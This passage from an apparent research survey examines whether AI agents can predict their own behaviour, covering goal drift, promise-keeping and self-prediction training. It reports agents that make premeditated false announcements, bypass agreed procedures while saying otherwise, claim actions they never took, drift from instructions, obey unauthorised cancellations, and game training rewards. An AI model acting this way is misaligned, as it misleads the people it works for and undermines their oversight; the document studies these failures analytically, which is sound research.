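Agents also seem to repeat their mistakes in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs and estimated that self-conditioning, or something like it, occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping tasks of WebShop and 48% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. These figures depend on the researchers' judgement, and an agent can repeat a mistake simply because the task is too hard for it.

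Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for a similar pattern in about 7,000 runs, in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. Lee counted a tool as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs. An agent was 22.7 percentage points more likely to call an unusual tool if its previous call was also to an unusual tool. Agents may have been drifting further off course, but an unexpected problem can also require several unusual tools in a row.

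If each call depended only on the one before, the effect of one unusual call would fade quickly, to about 5 percentage points (0.227²) after two calls and about 1 after three. One unusual call would then rarely ruin a run by itself. However, Lee found that the effect was stronger in runs that later failed.

Lee also compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Both groups kept to the usual tools about equally well for the first half of the run, and a significant difference appeared only at the three-quarter mark. Even an observer could not have used this measure early in a run to predict whether it would fail.

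### Goals under pressure

An agent can carry out each step competently and still lose track of its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a stock-trading simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in a fund. The agent then received emails and news articles supporting a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an instruction to change course.

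The researchers measured the share of its budget that the agent invested in stocks that fitted its goal, then compared this with a run that had no such pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share under pressure

A fall in the share from 80% to 60% counted as a drift of 0.2, and an increase counted as zero drift. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Drift was much lower when the prompt stated that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

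Even the emphatic prompt often did not prevent drift when an agent had to change what it was doing. In a second experiment, the agent pursued profit temporarily, as a step towards its main goal of reducing emissions, and then had to switch back. All four models drifted more after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still kept almost perfectly to its goal after 64 steps, when its context held more than 90,000 tokens. Agents generally drifted more by failing to act than by taking the wrong actions, because they left old investments in place even when they chose the right new ones.

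Arike and colleagues then tested two explanations. One was that the agents drifted because the original instructions were far back in the context. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long run of one repeated token. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance alone could not explain the result.

The other explanation was that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies and tool calls with random text. An agent that was only copying would produce more random text and never return to its goal. Drift increased with the number of random replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive". Random text is also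 an odd substitute for a sensible record of trading.

### Taking over another agent's drift

Newer models drift much less in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these newer models drifted over 30 steps of pressure, although GPT-4o mini still did.

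The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in the longest version of the goal-switching experiment.

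Some of this inherited drift came from failing to undo earlier actions. The newer models took over GPT-4o mini's investments along with its record, and in the goal-switching experiment they often invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks. An agent that takes over a half-finished code repair could similarly write good new code but leave its predecessor's bad changes in place.

Models can also keep repeating patterns from the record of their own earlier actions. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude with reasoning usually adopted it, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

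The results depended heavily on the setting. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but came under pressure from staff messages and patient deaths to treat the sickest first. When models took over from a record in which the agent had already drifted, most soon returned to their instructions. This may be because ordering a queue of patients is simpler than managing a portfolio. In these studies, drift means departing from instructions, whether or not the instructions are good.

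The kind of pressure also matters. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rules in their system prompts more often when the pressure appealed to a value such as privacy or security. Rule-breaking also increased with the number of steps, but much less consistently.

When nobody is trying to divert them, current agents seem to drift very little, even over several hours. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (November 2026) had agents build browser games from scratch, which typically took around a thousand model calls and several rounds of compaction. The researchers sampled actions from each quarter of a run, and another model judged that 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled actions still served the task, compared with 100% of GPT-6 Astra's and 96.1% of Kimi K3's. On the largest games, Kimi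 K3 did worst in the first quarter of the run. Most of its violations were of instructions about how to work, such as starting to code when asked only to plan.

The agents followed their plans slightly less closely late in the task. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's actions that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter. Nearly all the other actions still served the goal, and they usually departed from the plan because someone had approved additional work after the agent wrote it. These percentages are much higher than those in the previous section because they count single actions, not whole plans.

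### News from the environment

Many departures begin with something the agent finds out, such as a bug in a third-party library, so forecasting them requires predicting the environment as well as the agent. Training can improve predictions about the environment separately. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (June 2026) trained a Qwen model to predict what a tool or computer would return after a given action. During training, the model made single predictions and used no tools. They tested the model as an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, before and after this training. When its reasoning predicted the result of its next action, the prediction was correct 69.9% of the time before the training and 78.3% after it.

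In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages because it did not recognise the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the server's mail routing would be enough, and it tried one routing setting after another until it ran out of time. The trained model correctly predicted that the server would reject the address before applying the routing settings, so the model added the address to the list of known recipients and completed the task. Across the whole collection of tasks, the success rate rose from 33% to 40%.

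The measured improvement covers only steps where the model stated a prediction, and training may have changed how often it did so. Each prediction also covered only the next step. If errors were independent, the chance of correctly predicting five results in a row would rise from 17% to 29%, still too low for a detailed forecast of a long run. The experiment also did not test whether the model could predict its own actions. A model could become much better at predicting what a mail server will do without learning anything about its own behavior after three hours of failed attempts.

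### Does drift keep growing?

Drift does not have to increase with every step. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that it levelled off in conversations of about ten turns. The paper measured drift as the KL divergence between a model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for staying on task. KL divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

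In one of their tasks, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal style. At each turn, a new request conflicted with these rules, for example by asking for a personal anecdote. Dongre and colleagues described the change in divergence *D* from one turn to the next with a straight line:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *D*ₜ + noise

If *b* is negative, divergence tends to move toward −*a*/*b*, the level at which it stops changing on average. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432, which gives a level of about 20.4. For Llama 3.1 70B, *a* was 15.507 and *b* was −1.049, which gives 14.8.

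The table applies the formula for five turns, starting from zero and without noise. The last column uses invented values (*a* = 3 and *b* = −0.2) to illustrate gradual drift.

| Turn | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gradual drift (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 16.6 | 14.7 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 20.7 | 14.8 | 10.1 |
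| Final level | 20.4 | 14.8 | 15.0 |

The 70B model reaches its level almost immediately. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards this level, but random variation is a simpler explanation. If the divergence at each turn were a random number around a fixed average, independent of the turn before, an unusually high number would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted *b* would be close to −1. The results therefore show that divergence did not build up over these few turns, but they give little evidence of a force that corrects it.

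Reminders of the goal usually reduced drift. In a second task, the models played customers in a simulated shop or airline, and the researchers restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and another model's ratings of how well the models kept to the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for the 8B model from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised it for the 70B model from 14.8 to 15.7.

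The straight line also gives implausible predictions for the 8B model with reminders, for which *b* was −2.444. With that value, repeatedly applying the formula produces swings that keep growing and never settle at any level. The method may be too simple, or eight turns may be too few for a good estimate.

*AMEL* (2026) found a similar levelling off over longer contexts. Models made yes-or-no judgements after reading 5 to 50 earlier ones, 90% of which had the same answer. The earlier judgements biased the new one, but the bias did not grow as more were added.

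This result is compatible with self-conditioning, because *AMEL* increased the number of earlier answers but kept the proportion the same, while Sinha and colleagues increased the proportion of errors. A model may respond mainly to the proportion of its record that is bad. If so, its behaviour could stay stable for hours and then worsen after a run of failures. Neither study tested this directly.

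If drift does level off, it is easier to forecast. An engineer could measure how often an agent breaks a rule after an hour and expect a similar rate after three hours, without predicting every step. But the agent has to make its first forecast before this evidence exists.

### Forecasting a long context from a short one

An agent that forecasts its behaviour at the start of a task does so from a short context. Later in the task, the same network will be responding to a long and very different context that includes several hours of its own work. The forecast could therefore be wrong even if the model could accurately simulate how it would respond now.

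The running-total task shows how large the error could be. A model that checked its ability at the first turn would correctly find that it was almost perfect. If it assumed that it would stay 99% accurate on every turn, it would predict an 86% chance of completing 15 turns, but the actual chance was below 50%.

A model's stated beliefs can also change as it reads more. According to *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Behaviour changed in line with stated beliefs. An agent that accurately reports what it would refuse to do could therefore act differently later in the task.

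Compaction can remove the reason for a forecast. An agent whose instructions forbid it to touch the customer database might have good reason to predict that it never will. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes how a summary of earlier work can leave out such safety rules, because a rule that has not yet come up looks irrelevant to the task. The agent would then continue without the rule behind its forecast. Compaction can also make an agent forget its own intentions, which matters most when it has promised something to someone.

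Short tests, like early forecasts, may not predict how a model will handle conflicting instructions after 30 steps. Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt and immediately contradicted it in a user message. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the most likely to adopt another agent's drift.

A model asked for a new forecast later in the run would have the longer context, but its earlier statements could affect its answer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' own earlier replies raised the stated confidence of some models and lowered that of others. A correction fitted to forecasts made at the start might therefore not work for forecasts made halfway through.

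A forecaster that shares the agent's context might also become biased toward the session-store theory. The shared context could then help it predict that the agent will keep editing the session store, but make it overestimate the chance that this will fix the bug. Researchers could test this by replacing the agent's earlier replies with neutral text and asking for the forecast again. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) used such replacements with Qwen3-8B to study how the model's earlier replies influenced its final answer.

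The closest evidence on whether agents can foresee their own drift comes from asking them about their goal afterwards. At the end of each run in their hardest experiment, Arike and colleagues asked the agent what goal it was following. Models that had drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated the wrong goal, so the agents' answers reflected what they had done. But the newer models tested by Menon and colleagues often recognised the right goal while failing to pursue it.

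Neither Arike and colleagues nor Menon and colleagues asked agents to predict their drift. Their trading simulation would suit such a test. Before the first trade, one copy of the agent could predict what share of its budget it will have invested in line with its goal after 30 steps of pressure. A second copy could make the same prediction after reading a long record from another run, and a third could predict the share for AI agents in general. If the second copy predicted the drift better than the first, that would suggest the first copy's short context contributed to its error.

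## Do agents keep the promises they make?

The best recent models usually keep a simple promise if nobody interferes, but models routinely break promises in games where breaking them is to their advantage. A broken promise doesn't always mean that the agent predicted its own behaviour badly. The table lists four ways a promise can fail, with examples from the login repair.

| Why the promise fails | Example | What the agent got wrong |
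|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot keep it | It promises to message the engineer at 9 am, but it will not run again until she writes | What its harness allows |
| It misses the moment | The overnight tests finish while it is working on another bug, and it never messages her | How well it would remember |
| It breaks the promise when keeping it is costly | It promises to run the full test suite, then skips it because it takes nine hours | What it would do when the cost became clear |
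| It never meant to keep it | It promises to run the suite while privately planning to skip it | Nothing about itself, but it misled her |

### Promises the agent cannot keep

A chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it cannot keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow." Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment, because nothing in the agent's tools or harness could carry it out. Anyone who knows how the agent is set up can recognise an empty commitment without waiting to see what the agent does.

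In an October 2026 study, five models received 293 requests, such as for a reminder to pay the rent or a message when some tests finished. In the simplest setup, the model had no tools and no information about when it would run again. Other setups added basic tools, and some of these also added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to staff. A reply failed if it promised something impossible, claimed to have done something it had not, or promised something possible without making the necessary tool call.

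Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, tested without tools, failed in 45.9% of replies. Most failures were promises the models had no way to keep, but 8.7% of replies claimed an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies and usually told the user that it could not do what they asked. Its result is less certain because it judged all the replies, including its own.

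The figure for the open models is probably too high. The judge flagged some replies that human annotators accepted, and counting all of those as correct would lower the failure rate to about 31.5%. The researchers also wrote about half of the requests themselves, and the failure rate was only 26% on requests based on real voice-assistant commands.

Many of these failures came from missing information. When the researchers added a few sentences explaining that the model could not act between messages or remember past conversations, the open models' failure rate fell to 25%. This information concerns the harness, so a model could lack it even with perfect information about its own tendencies.

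When the model had a scheduler, about 15% of replies failed with or without the same kind of explanation. A stricter instruction to call the right tool or admit that the task was impossible reduced failures in this setting by 4 percentage points, but it made models refuse 9 points more of the requests they could have served. Having the model rewrite flagged replies reduced failures by 12.5 points with almost no extra refusals, but this only removed the false promise, so the user still had no reminder.

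### Promises the agent forgets

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, July 2026) tested it in eight models over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decided whether any of its deferred tasks was due. Some of the 81 tasks had a set time, and others depended on an event, such as an appointment slot opening. The agent could see some of these events only by checking its email or another source. The list of possible actions also contained decoys.

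The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions taken at the wrong time:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

An agent that completed 60 of the 81 tasks on time and took 20 wrong actions would score 120 / (120 + 20 + 21), or about 75%. An agent that tried everything at every step would miss few tasks but score very low.

The eight models averaged 65.1% in the best setup, which let agents switch on regular reminders to check for changes. The paper's abstract gives this as GPT-5.4's score, but GPT-5.4 reached 79.1%. The models averaged 62.8% with a to-do list and 60.0% with no aid. These differences are weak evidence, because every agent went through the same week. The reminders' lead over the list also depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, which scored 72% with reminders and 48% with the list. Without that model, the list would have led slightly, at 65.0% to 64.1%.

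Agents did much worse on some kinds of task. They completed only half of the tasks they had heard about on an earlier day, even in the setup that worked best for those tasks. When reminders were optional, they completed only 10% of the tasks whose cue appeared somewhere other than the clock. A promise to message the engineer when the tests finish is one such task if the agent has to check for the result itself.

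Better software can help an agent remember what it intended to do. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores each unfinished intention with the evidence for it and separately checks whether it is time to act. The system raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the same test from 52% to 76% and cut the share of missed tasks from 57% to 25%.

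In October 2026, Wei and colleagues used a simulated workplace chat to test whether agents keep their promises, unlike PM-Bench, which gave agents tasks without having them promise to do them. In one episode, the agent had promised to order monitor arms once a quote arrived and had to answer unrelated questions until then. When nobody cancelled the request, Llama 3.1 8B failed to keep its promise in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Luna in 36%.

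GPT-6.1 Sol failed to keep its promise in 17% of runs, all of them in one faulty task. The task was to post an announcement, but the text was missing, so Sol asked for it and never received it. Sol kept its promise in all 60 runs of the other five kinds of task. However, these runs had at most 29 steps, and over several hours an agent might lose track of a promise through compaction or drift.

### Promises the agent breaks when it pays

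To study broken promises, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, had nine models play six games in April 2026. Each game lasted one round. The model learned what it and the other players had publicly announced, then privately chose an action. The researchers listed every combination of announcements and calculated how much the model could gain by breaking its own:

gain = best payoff available − payoff from keeping the promise

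This assumes that the other players keep their promises. In the Diner's Dilemma, for example, five people split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, while an expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10. If everyone orders the cheap dish as announced, each gains $3. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16 and each person pays $3.20. The diner who broke the promise then gains $6.80, which is $3.80 more than by keeping it, and everyone else gains only $1.80.

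Models were less willing to break a promise when doing so harmed the group. They broke promises in 73% of the cases where they could profit without harming the group, but in only 38% of the cases where they would profit at its expense. The next table gives the overall rates.

| Model | Promises broken |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% |
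| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% |

The researchers assigned each possible announcement equally often, so a model that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two actions and five times out of six in the three games with six actions. This baseline averages 66.7%. GPT-5 mini broke its announcements at exactly these rates in all six games, so it probably ignored them.

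Shi and colleagues used another model to assess the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. By its assessment, most models usually showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise. They seem to have chosen the action with the highest payoff without considering the promise, although their written reasoning may not include everything that influenced the choice.

This experiment shows how much an announcement constrains a model, but it shows little about whether the model can predict its own actions, because the models did not choose what to promise. GPT-5 mini might have answered correctly if someone had asked it beforehand what it would order.

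### Promises the agent never meant to keep

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose its action after seeing the others' announcements. The researchers called a broken announcement premeditated if the agent had already planned to do something else. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, over 90% of those announcements were premeditated.

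The private plan is a self-forecast, so the next table compares its accuracy with that of the public announcement. The table covers the three games with two possible actions and uses the published results for groups in which all five agents were the same model. In the El Farol Bar game, a player benefits from going to the bar only if fewer than half of the players go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, someone has to give up a small reward or everyone suffers a large loss.

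| Game | Model | Action matched private plan | Action matched public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5% | 73.3% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 1.6% |
| El Farol Bar | GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 50.7% |
| El Farol Bar | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 63.4% |
| El Farol Bar | Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 1.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 53.7% | 70.8% |
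| Volunteer's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.4% | 38.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 34.3% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 predicted its own action almost perfectly in private and announced the opposite in public. Better self-knowledge would not have made its announcements true, because they were false out of dishonesty. The harness may have made the private predictions more accurate, though, by showing each agent its plan again just before it acted.

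In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, GPT-5.2's private plan correctly predicted its action only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and its public announcement was a better predictor. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement, it had usually changed its mind after seeing what the others announced. This was a failure of self-prediction, although the agent could not have known the others' announcements when it wrote its plan.

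How often a model broke its announcements also depended on the game and the round. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, and it never broke one in a game about shared effort. Llama often announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off than if everyone had ordered the expensive dish.

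Relying on these announcements could be costly. When one Llama agent played the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents and announced first, it earned an average of $0.02 per round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the Claude agents said they would, but the Claude agents ordered the expensive one.

### When someone else cancels the promise

An agent can also break a promise because the wrong person tells it to. A colleague cannot normally release the agent from a promise it made to someone else. Wei and colleagues tested what happened when someone told the agent not to keep its promise.

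Larger models tended to obey anyone who told them to drop a promise. When there was no policy on who could cancel a request, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped its promise in 83% of runs after a colleague directly told it to, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89%. Some smaller models made the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promised action in 69% of runs after the person who had asked for it cancelled. In one run, an agent's forecast of its own behavior proved wrong within a few messages. It replied, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then booked the room.

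These errors needed different remedies. A paragraph explaining who may cancel a request led Sol to check with the person it had made the promise to, but Qwen3.5-9B still often acted on cancelled requests. When that person or someone they had named cancelled the request, letting Qwen3.5-9B keep a written record of its promises reduced the share of runs in which it acted anyway from 67% to 6%.

Without the policy, however, agents recorded unauthorised cancellations as valid and dropped more promises they should have kept. GPT-6 Luna handled 49% of cases correctly with the policy alone and 83% with both the policy and the record.

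### What a promise needs besides an accurate forecast

An agent that gives itself a 60% chance of sending a message may be perfectly calibrated, but the engineer still can't count on the message. If the harness sent the message automatically when the tests finished, the promise to send it would be reliable even if the model could predict nothing about itself.

If nobody releases the agent, the chance that it keeps a sincere promise is

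P(kept) = P(able) × P(remembers, if able) × P(acts, if able and remembers)

If these probabilities are 98%, 80% and 95%, the agent keeps about 74% of its promises. Raising the probability that it remembers from 80% to 98% would increase this to 91%, without making the agent any more willing to keep its word. A scheduler can provide both the ability to keep the promise and the reminder, if the agent calls it when it makes the promise.

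The agent also needs a reason to keep its promise when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Reputation might provide one, but it did not do so consistently in the repeated games. The agents rated one another's trustworthiness after each round and saw their own ratings of the others before the next. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last. In the Diner's Dilemma, it broke at least 90% in every round.

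Finally, other people need a way to check whether agents keep their promises. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow a procedure ten times out of ten and bypassed it every time. This was visible in the log of its tool calls, but its written replies were unreliable. For code, *AECP* (2026) proposes recording what agents promise one another and checking their work against the record. A check should also cover the purpose of the promise, since an agent asked to work for a certain time can meet the literal request by finishing early and then waiting.

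In theory, people or agents can check a promise before they act on it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) discusses games in which players can read one another's programs. A player can then choose to cooperate only with programs that will cooperate in return, although early versions of this idea worked only if the code matched exactly. An engineer could not learn from a language model's billions of parameters whether it will send a message, but she can easily check whether the harness has scheduled one.

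### Do the results from games apply to ordinary work?

The rates of broken promises in these games probably don't carry over to ordinary work. The agents were instructed to maximise their payoff and were shown exactly what each action was worth. Bluffing is a reasonable way to play such a game. In the repeated games, the agents had to state separately what they planned to do and what they would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates for deployed systems.

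Agents break promises in ordinary work, even when nobody has told them they would benefit. *CooperBench* (2026) tested pairs of coding agents that each had to add a feature to the same software. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25% of the time, a rate about 50% lower than that of a single agent doing both jobs. One cause was that agents did not make changes they had promised, while their partners assumed the changes were in place. The agents that broke promises may have forgotten them or run into difficulties, so these failures are not evidence of self-interest.

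Agents can also break their word when they have an easier alternative. In the tests for *The Compliance Gap*, models followed the agreed procedure 0% of the time when they had tools for delegating the work, and 75% of the time when the researchers removed those tools. As in the games, behaviour depended heavily on what else the agent could do, but here nobody had told the models what they would gain.

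By contrast, the promises that GPT-6.1 Sol kept in the workplace chat took little effort, usually a single tool call. None of these studies tested whether an agent keeps a promise in ordinary work as the effort required rises.

The login repair could provide such a test. Researchers could have an agent promise to run the full test suite, then vary how long the suite takes from one minute to nine hours. In a separate conversation, they would tell a copy of the agent the suite's running time and ask how likely the agent is to run it. If the agent breaks its promise to run the nine-hour suite and the copy predicted this, the problem is probably dishonesty. If the copy expected the agent to keep the promise, the problem is more likely poor self-knowledge.

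## Can self-prediction be trained?

Training can make models better at predicting themselves, but the gains are mostly narrow, and some come only from learning to answer in the right format. Training can also change the behaviour the model is learning to predict. An agent rewarded for accurate forecasts may learn to make them come true, which is useful or harmful depending on the forecast.

### Turning behaviour into training data

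The basic method, which Binder and colleagues used in 2024, is to sample a model's behaviour, turn the results into questions with known answers, and train the model to give those answers. In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues applied this method with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

The training prompts came from about 100 public datasets, excluding the four used for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed edits to each prompt, some meant to change the answer of Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, and others meant to leave it unchanged. For example, one algebra problem defined an operation as *a* + *b* + 1 and asked for its identity element, which is −1. Changing the last plus sign to a minus made the correct answer 1, and Qwen3-8B changed its choice. Adding an instruction to check a trivial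 property before answering did not change its choice. Each result became a training question ("Would this edit change your answer?") with a known answer.

Opus often misjudged how the other model would respond, so the researchers tested every edit and sent the failures back for revision. They also balanced the answers, since a model could otherwise do well by always predicting "no change".

A readable reply earned 0.5 points, and the prediction earned up to 1 more, scored in the same way as on their benchmark.

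The next table shows each model's average skill before and after training on all the question types together. As before, skill is the improvement over a dummy predictor. Because the dummy scores zero on the two free-text types, the table also gives a separate average for the other seven.

| Model | All nine types: before | After | Seven types: before | After | Share of the raw gain due to better predictions |
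|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.007 | +0.092 | −0.104 | 0.000 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.108 | +0.120 | −0.013 | −0.002 | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.080 | +0.127 | −0.027 | −0.001 | 38% |

All three models improved, but on the seven types they only matched the dummy predictor. They beat it by 0.07 to 0.11 at choosing which of three edits would affect their answer most.

The last column separates gains due to better predictions from gains due to more readable replies. Before training, GPT-OSS often ran out of space while reasoning and scored zero because it never answered. Most of its gain came from learning to finish its replies.

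A model can also earn the reward with little self-knowledge. Late in training, GPT-OSS had to predict its confidence in its answer to a problem. It misread this as a question about whether it could follow the requested format, replied 95%, and received the full reward.

### Does the skill transfer?

Training on one type of question sometimes helped with others. After Llama learned to estimate how often an edit would change its answer, its skill at predicting whether it would answer correctly rose from −0.048 to +0.029. But Qwen's skill at predicting its full output on the benchmark fell from 0.489 to 0.330 after training on that same task.

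Supervised training on the same data, in which the model learns to reproduce the known answers, did not transfer reliably to question types outside the training set, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not fix this. Copying answers may teach a model little beyond the form of one question, while reinforcement learning lets it keep whatever reasoning leads to a good score.

Zeng and colleagues also built training data from longer interactions. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user in conversations of up to ten turns, some with simulated tools. The conversations tested the model for 20 behaviours, such as flattery and self-preservation, and a judge model scored how strongly each behaviour appeared.

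The researchers then made one change to each conversation and had the model continue from there. In one conversation about workplace meals, they changed the system prompt to make the model prioritise animal welfare. The judge scored the new version too. In training, the model was given a description of the behaviour and the change, and had to predict the judge's new score. It saw neither conversation, so it had to work out how the change would affect its later behaviour. The researchers also withheld the original score, because the new score was usually close to it and the model could have copied it.

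Predicting behavior over ten turns is closer to forecasting a full run than predicting a single answer is, though ten turns is still short. Training only on these questions improved Llama's and GPT-OSS's performance on the single-prompt benchmark but worsened Qwen's.

Here too, a model could score well by relying on general expectations about AI assistants. GPT-OSS predicted a score of 2 for deferring to a user, reasoning that it would correct the user's mistake, and received full marks. Most assistants would probably predict the same. Asking the model to predict the score of AI agents in general would help show whether the training taught it anything about itself.

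### Learning to forecast costs

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast token use in a box-pushing puzzle. As in their replay tests, the model had to either predict a range for the remaining tokens or classify success as impossible.

Supervised training raised the accuracy of a model's feasibility judgements from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were impossible, so giving the same verdict every time would have scored 50%, and measuring from 25.5% makes the gain look larger than it was.

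Cost ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true cost in 10.5% of the feasible cases. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised this to 47% at best, with midpoints typically 28% away from the true cost. Supervised training on very wide ranges raised coverage above 90%, but the midpoints were typically off by about 170%, which makes the ranges nearly useless for planning.

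Without supervised training, reinforcement learning first taught the model to give up by answering "impossible". A correct "impossible" earned 0.2 points, while a range that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8, with narrower ranges earning more. Half of the cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned an average of 0.10 points, almost five times the 0.021 that the untrained model's own attempts earned.

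After training, the models' predicted ranges contained the true cost 78.5% of the time in the warehouse simulation but never in software repairs. Models trained on one task earned only 17% to 36% as much reward on another.

These gains may not all be in self-prediction. The puzzle labels used token counts recorded from an API, so a different model may have produced the attempts. In that case, Qwen learned to predict another model's token use.

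### The fixed-point problem

Suppose a model gives in to pushback 40% of the time. Researchers train it to predict that rate, but the training also lowers the rate to 25%. The model still predicts 40%, as it was trained to, so its forecast is 15 percentage points too high.

The researchers could measure the new rate and retrain the original model with 25% as the answer. Whether this works depends on how the training affects the model's behaviour, and the table shows three invented possibilities.

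| Round | Any training lowers the rate to 25% | The rate becomes 5% plus half the stated figure | The rate becomes 73% minus 1.2 times the stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says 40%, does 25% | Says 40%, does 25% | Says 40%, does 25% |
| 2 | Says 25%, does 25% | Says 25%, does 17.5% | Says 25%, does 43% |
| 3 | Says 25%, does 25% | Says 17.5%, does 13.8% | Says 43%, does 21.4% |
| 4 | Says 25%, does 25% | Says 13.8%, does 11.9% | Says 21.4%, does 47.3% |

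A fixed point is a rate that matches both what the model states and what it does after training. The first model reaches a fixed point in the second round, and the second model approaches one at 10%. The third has a fixed point at about 33%, but each round moves it further away because its behaviour changes too much in response to the training.

Blandfort and Pawar measured such shifts in September 2026. They asked four models yes-or-no questions about their behaviour in 151 categories, varying the wording so that the answer affirming a behaviour was sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no". A model that affirms a behaviour 70% of the time when that means saying "yes" and 50% when it means saying "no" has a gap of 20 points. The gap measures a tendency to say "yes", and it differs between models much more than the rates at which they affirm behaviours.

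In supervised training, each model read several example questions and learned to state how many of 100 similar ones it would answer with "yes". The researchers then measured the behaviour again on categories they had kept out of training.

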